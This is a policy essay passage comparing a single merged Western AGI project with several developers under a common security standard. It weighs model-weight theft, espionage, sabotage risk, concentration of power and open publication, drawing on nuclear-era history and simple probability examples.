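In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that rivals would make more effort to steal them and might try earlier, before the defences were ready. They do not know which effect would be larger.

As an invented example, suppose a state launches five operations a year. Against five companies with equally valuable secrets, each operation has a 10% chance of stealing everything its target has. A merged project is better guarded, so each operation has only a 5% chance, but the state aims all five at it.

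| | Five companies | One merged project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an operation succeeds | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one theft in the year | 41% | 23% |
| Average share of all the secrets lost | 10% | 23% |

If any one of the five models would be enough for a catastrophic attack, the chance of at least one theft matters most, and merging helps. But if a rival state wants as much American knowledge as it can get, the average share stolen matters more. The merged project would then have to reduce each operation's chance of success to about 2% to match the five companies. Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion by another route. They expect centralisation to protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

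A merger also does not by itself reduce the number of people who know the secrets. Suppose each of the five companies trusts 200 people with its best methods, and each of those people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a spy. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 is a spy is about 63%, whether they work for five companies or one. But in a merged project that shares knowledge freely, a spy learns all five companies' methods. If the project trusts only 300 people, the chance of having a spy falls to 26%. The drop comes from restricting access, which the separate companies could also do.

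### Espionage and rivalry between states

A national project would be hard to hide. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin after noticing that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission. If hundreds of well-known AI researchers left their companies and fell silent, foreign governments would notice too. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal American models, or slow down the United States by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

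Harris and Harris expect sabotage as well as theft. A rival could wait until an American project was close to success, copy the model, and then damage the data centre so that the Americans could not finish first. They describe attacks costing $20,000 that could disable a multibillion-dollar facility for six months. The project would then have to stop or move its model to a less secure site. Having several developers would reduce this vulnerability, because if one were attacked the others could continue.

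Active counterintelligence risks retaliation because it disrupts another country's AI projects. Harris and Harris accept this, but argue that building superintelligence would probably provoke China anyway, whoever built it. This is plausible, but a government has more ways to calm a rival if it has not already attacked the rival's laboratories.

Getting a technology even slightly sooner can affect how a state behaves. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, and Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev argue that he changed his mind partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. In AI, a country with a clear lead has time to delay a dangerous model while it works on safety. If spies reduce that lead, delay becomes riskier. Spying can occasionally give a government less reason to rush, by showing that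 its rival is far behind when it would otherwise have to assume the worst.

### Concentrated power

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that one Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A small group could use the most capable AI to seize control of a country, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover that someone had secretly made the AI loyal to that group. Aschenbrenner thinks private control is more dangerous, because a chief executive could end up with military power, while the US government answers to courts, laws and voters. Those checks depend on outsiders learning what the project is doing. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, the Manhattan Project's security officials also worked to keep it secret from Congress and the American public.

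Concentrated power could itself lead to leaks. According to the Nuclear Museum, Hall said in 1997 that he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons was dangerous. An employee of a single AI project might have the same fear about AI and decide that giving the model to another country would make the world safer. Good pay would do little to dissuade such a person, but credible outside oversight might help by giving worried staff an alternative to leaking.

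Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting the project's power by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. That would spread the benefits but also bring back some of the suppliers, customers and connections that a merger was meant to remove.

### Publishing instead of guarding

In *Situational awareness on A(S/G)I*, Bednar (2024) would prefer AI companies to work fully in the open. If they will not, he wants them to pay for strong security without government help. Openness would remove the reason to steal, since anyone could download the files that a thief might otherwise bribe an engineer to get. It would also end the suspicion of foreign staff and let outside researchers look for dangerous flaws.

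But publication gives the model to everyone, including criminals who could never have stolen it, and the developer cannot recall the copies, as happened with LLaMA. If a secret model has a 20% chance of reaching one hostile state, publishing it raises that chance to 100% for that state and every other. This is acceptable only if hostile states and criminals could do little damage with the model. A company would also find it harder to recover billions of dollars in training costs if competitors could offer the same model for free. Thieves would still have a reason to steal the chips needed to run it.

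In August 1945, within a week of bombing Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Officials thought that citizens deserved to know about the weapon and that the Soviets would soon learn most of the report's contents anyway. They also hoped the report would show former staff and journalists what they could discuss. It left out important details, but Soviet engineers used it as a guide and filled some of the gaps with material from spies. An AI developer that publishes a partial account of its methods should therefore consider what a rival may already have stolen.

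Some kinds of publication carry less risk. A developer can share methods for making AI safe, which it wants rivals to adopt. It can also release older models once they add little to what is already freely available. Regular releases would make theft less attractive, because a thief would only get access to a model months before its release.

### Several developers under one security standard

Governments could keep the companies separate and require them all to protect their most dangerous models to the same high standard, such as the draft SL5 standard. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why the US government could not secure several projects, either by providing the protection itself or by making the companies responsible for it. Intelligence agencies could warn every developer about a foreign operation and pursue the spies without owning the labs. Competing companies could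 still check one another's claims, and no single theft would expose everything.

This approach duplicates a lot of work. If each of five developers hired the ten experts on state hackers that RAND recommends for SL4, they would need 50. Such people are scarce, and a merged project could hire the best ten or twenty. Developers could save money by renting separate locked areas at a few government-guarded sites, but an attack on one site could then stop work at several developers. If a common standard led everyone to buy the same protective hardware, they could also all share the same weakness. Regulators could reduce that risk by specifying which attacks a system must withstand and letting developers choose different designs.

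Merging the companies or securing them separately would take time. Harris and Harris report early findings from several teams that existing data centres cannot be upgraded to the security they consider necessary, so either option would need new buildings. But a merger would also require the companies to combine their staff, networks and files, which would give spies unusual opportunities while people were still learning who was allowed to see what. Government background checks can take months or years, whereas separate companies could start restricting access to their weights immediately.

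A common standard therefore looks better than a merger if theft is the only concern and the government can enforce the standard. Companies in a close race have reason to postpone expensive precautions, so a regulator would need the power to stop a developer from training or running its most capable models until it met the standard.
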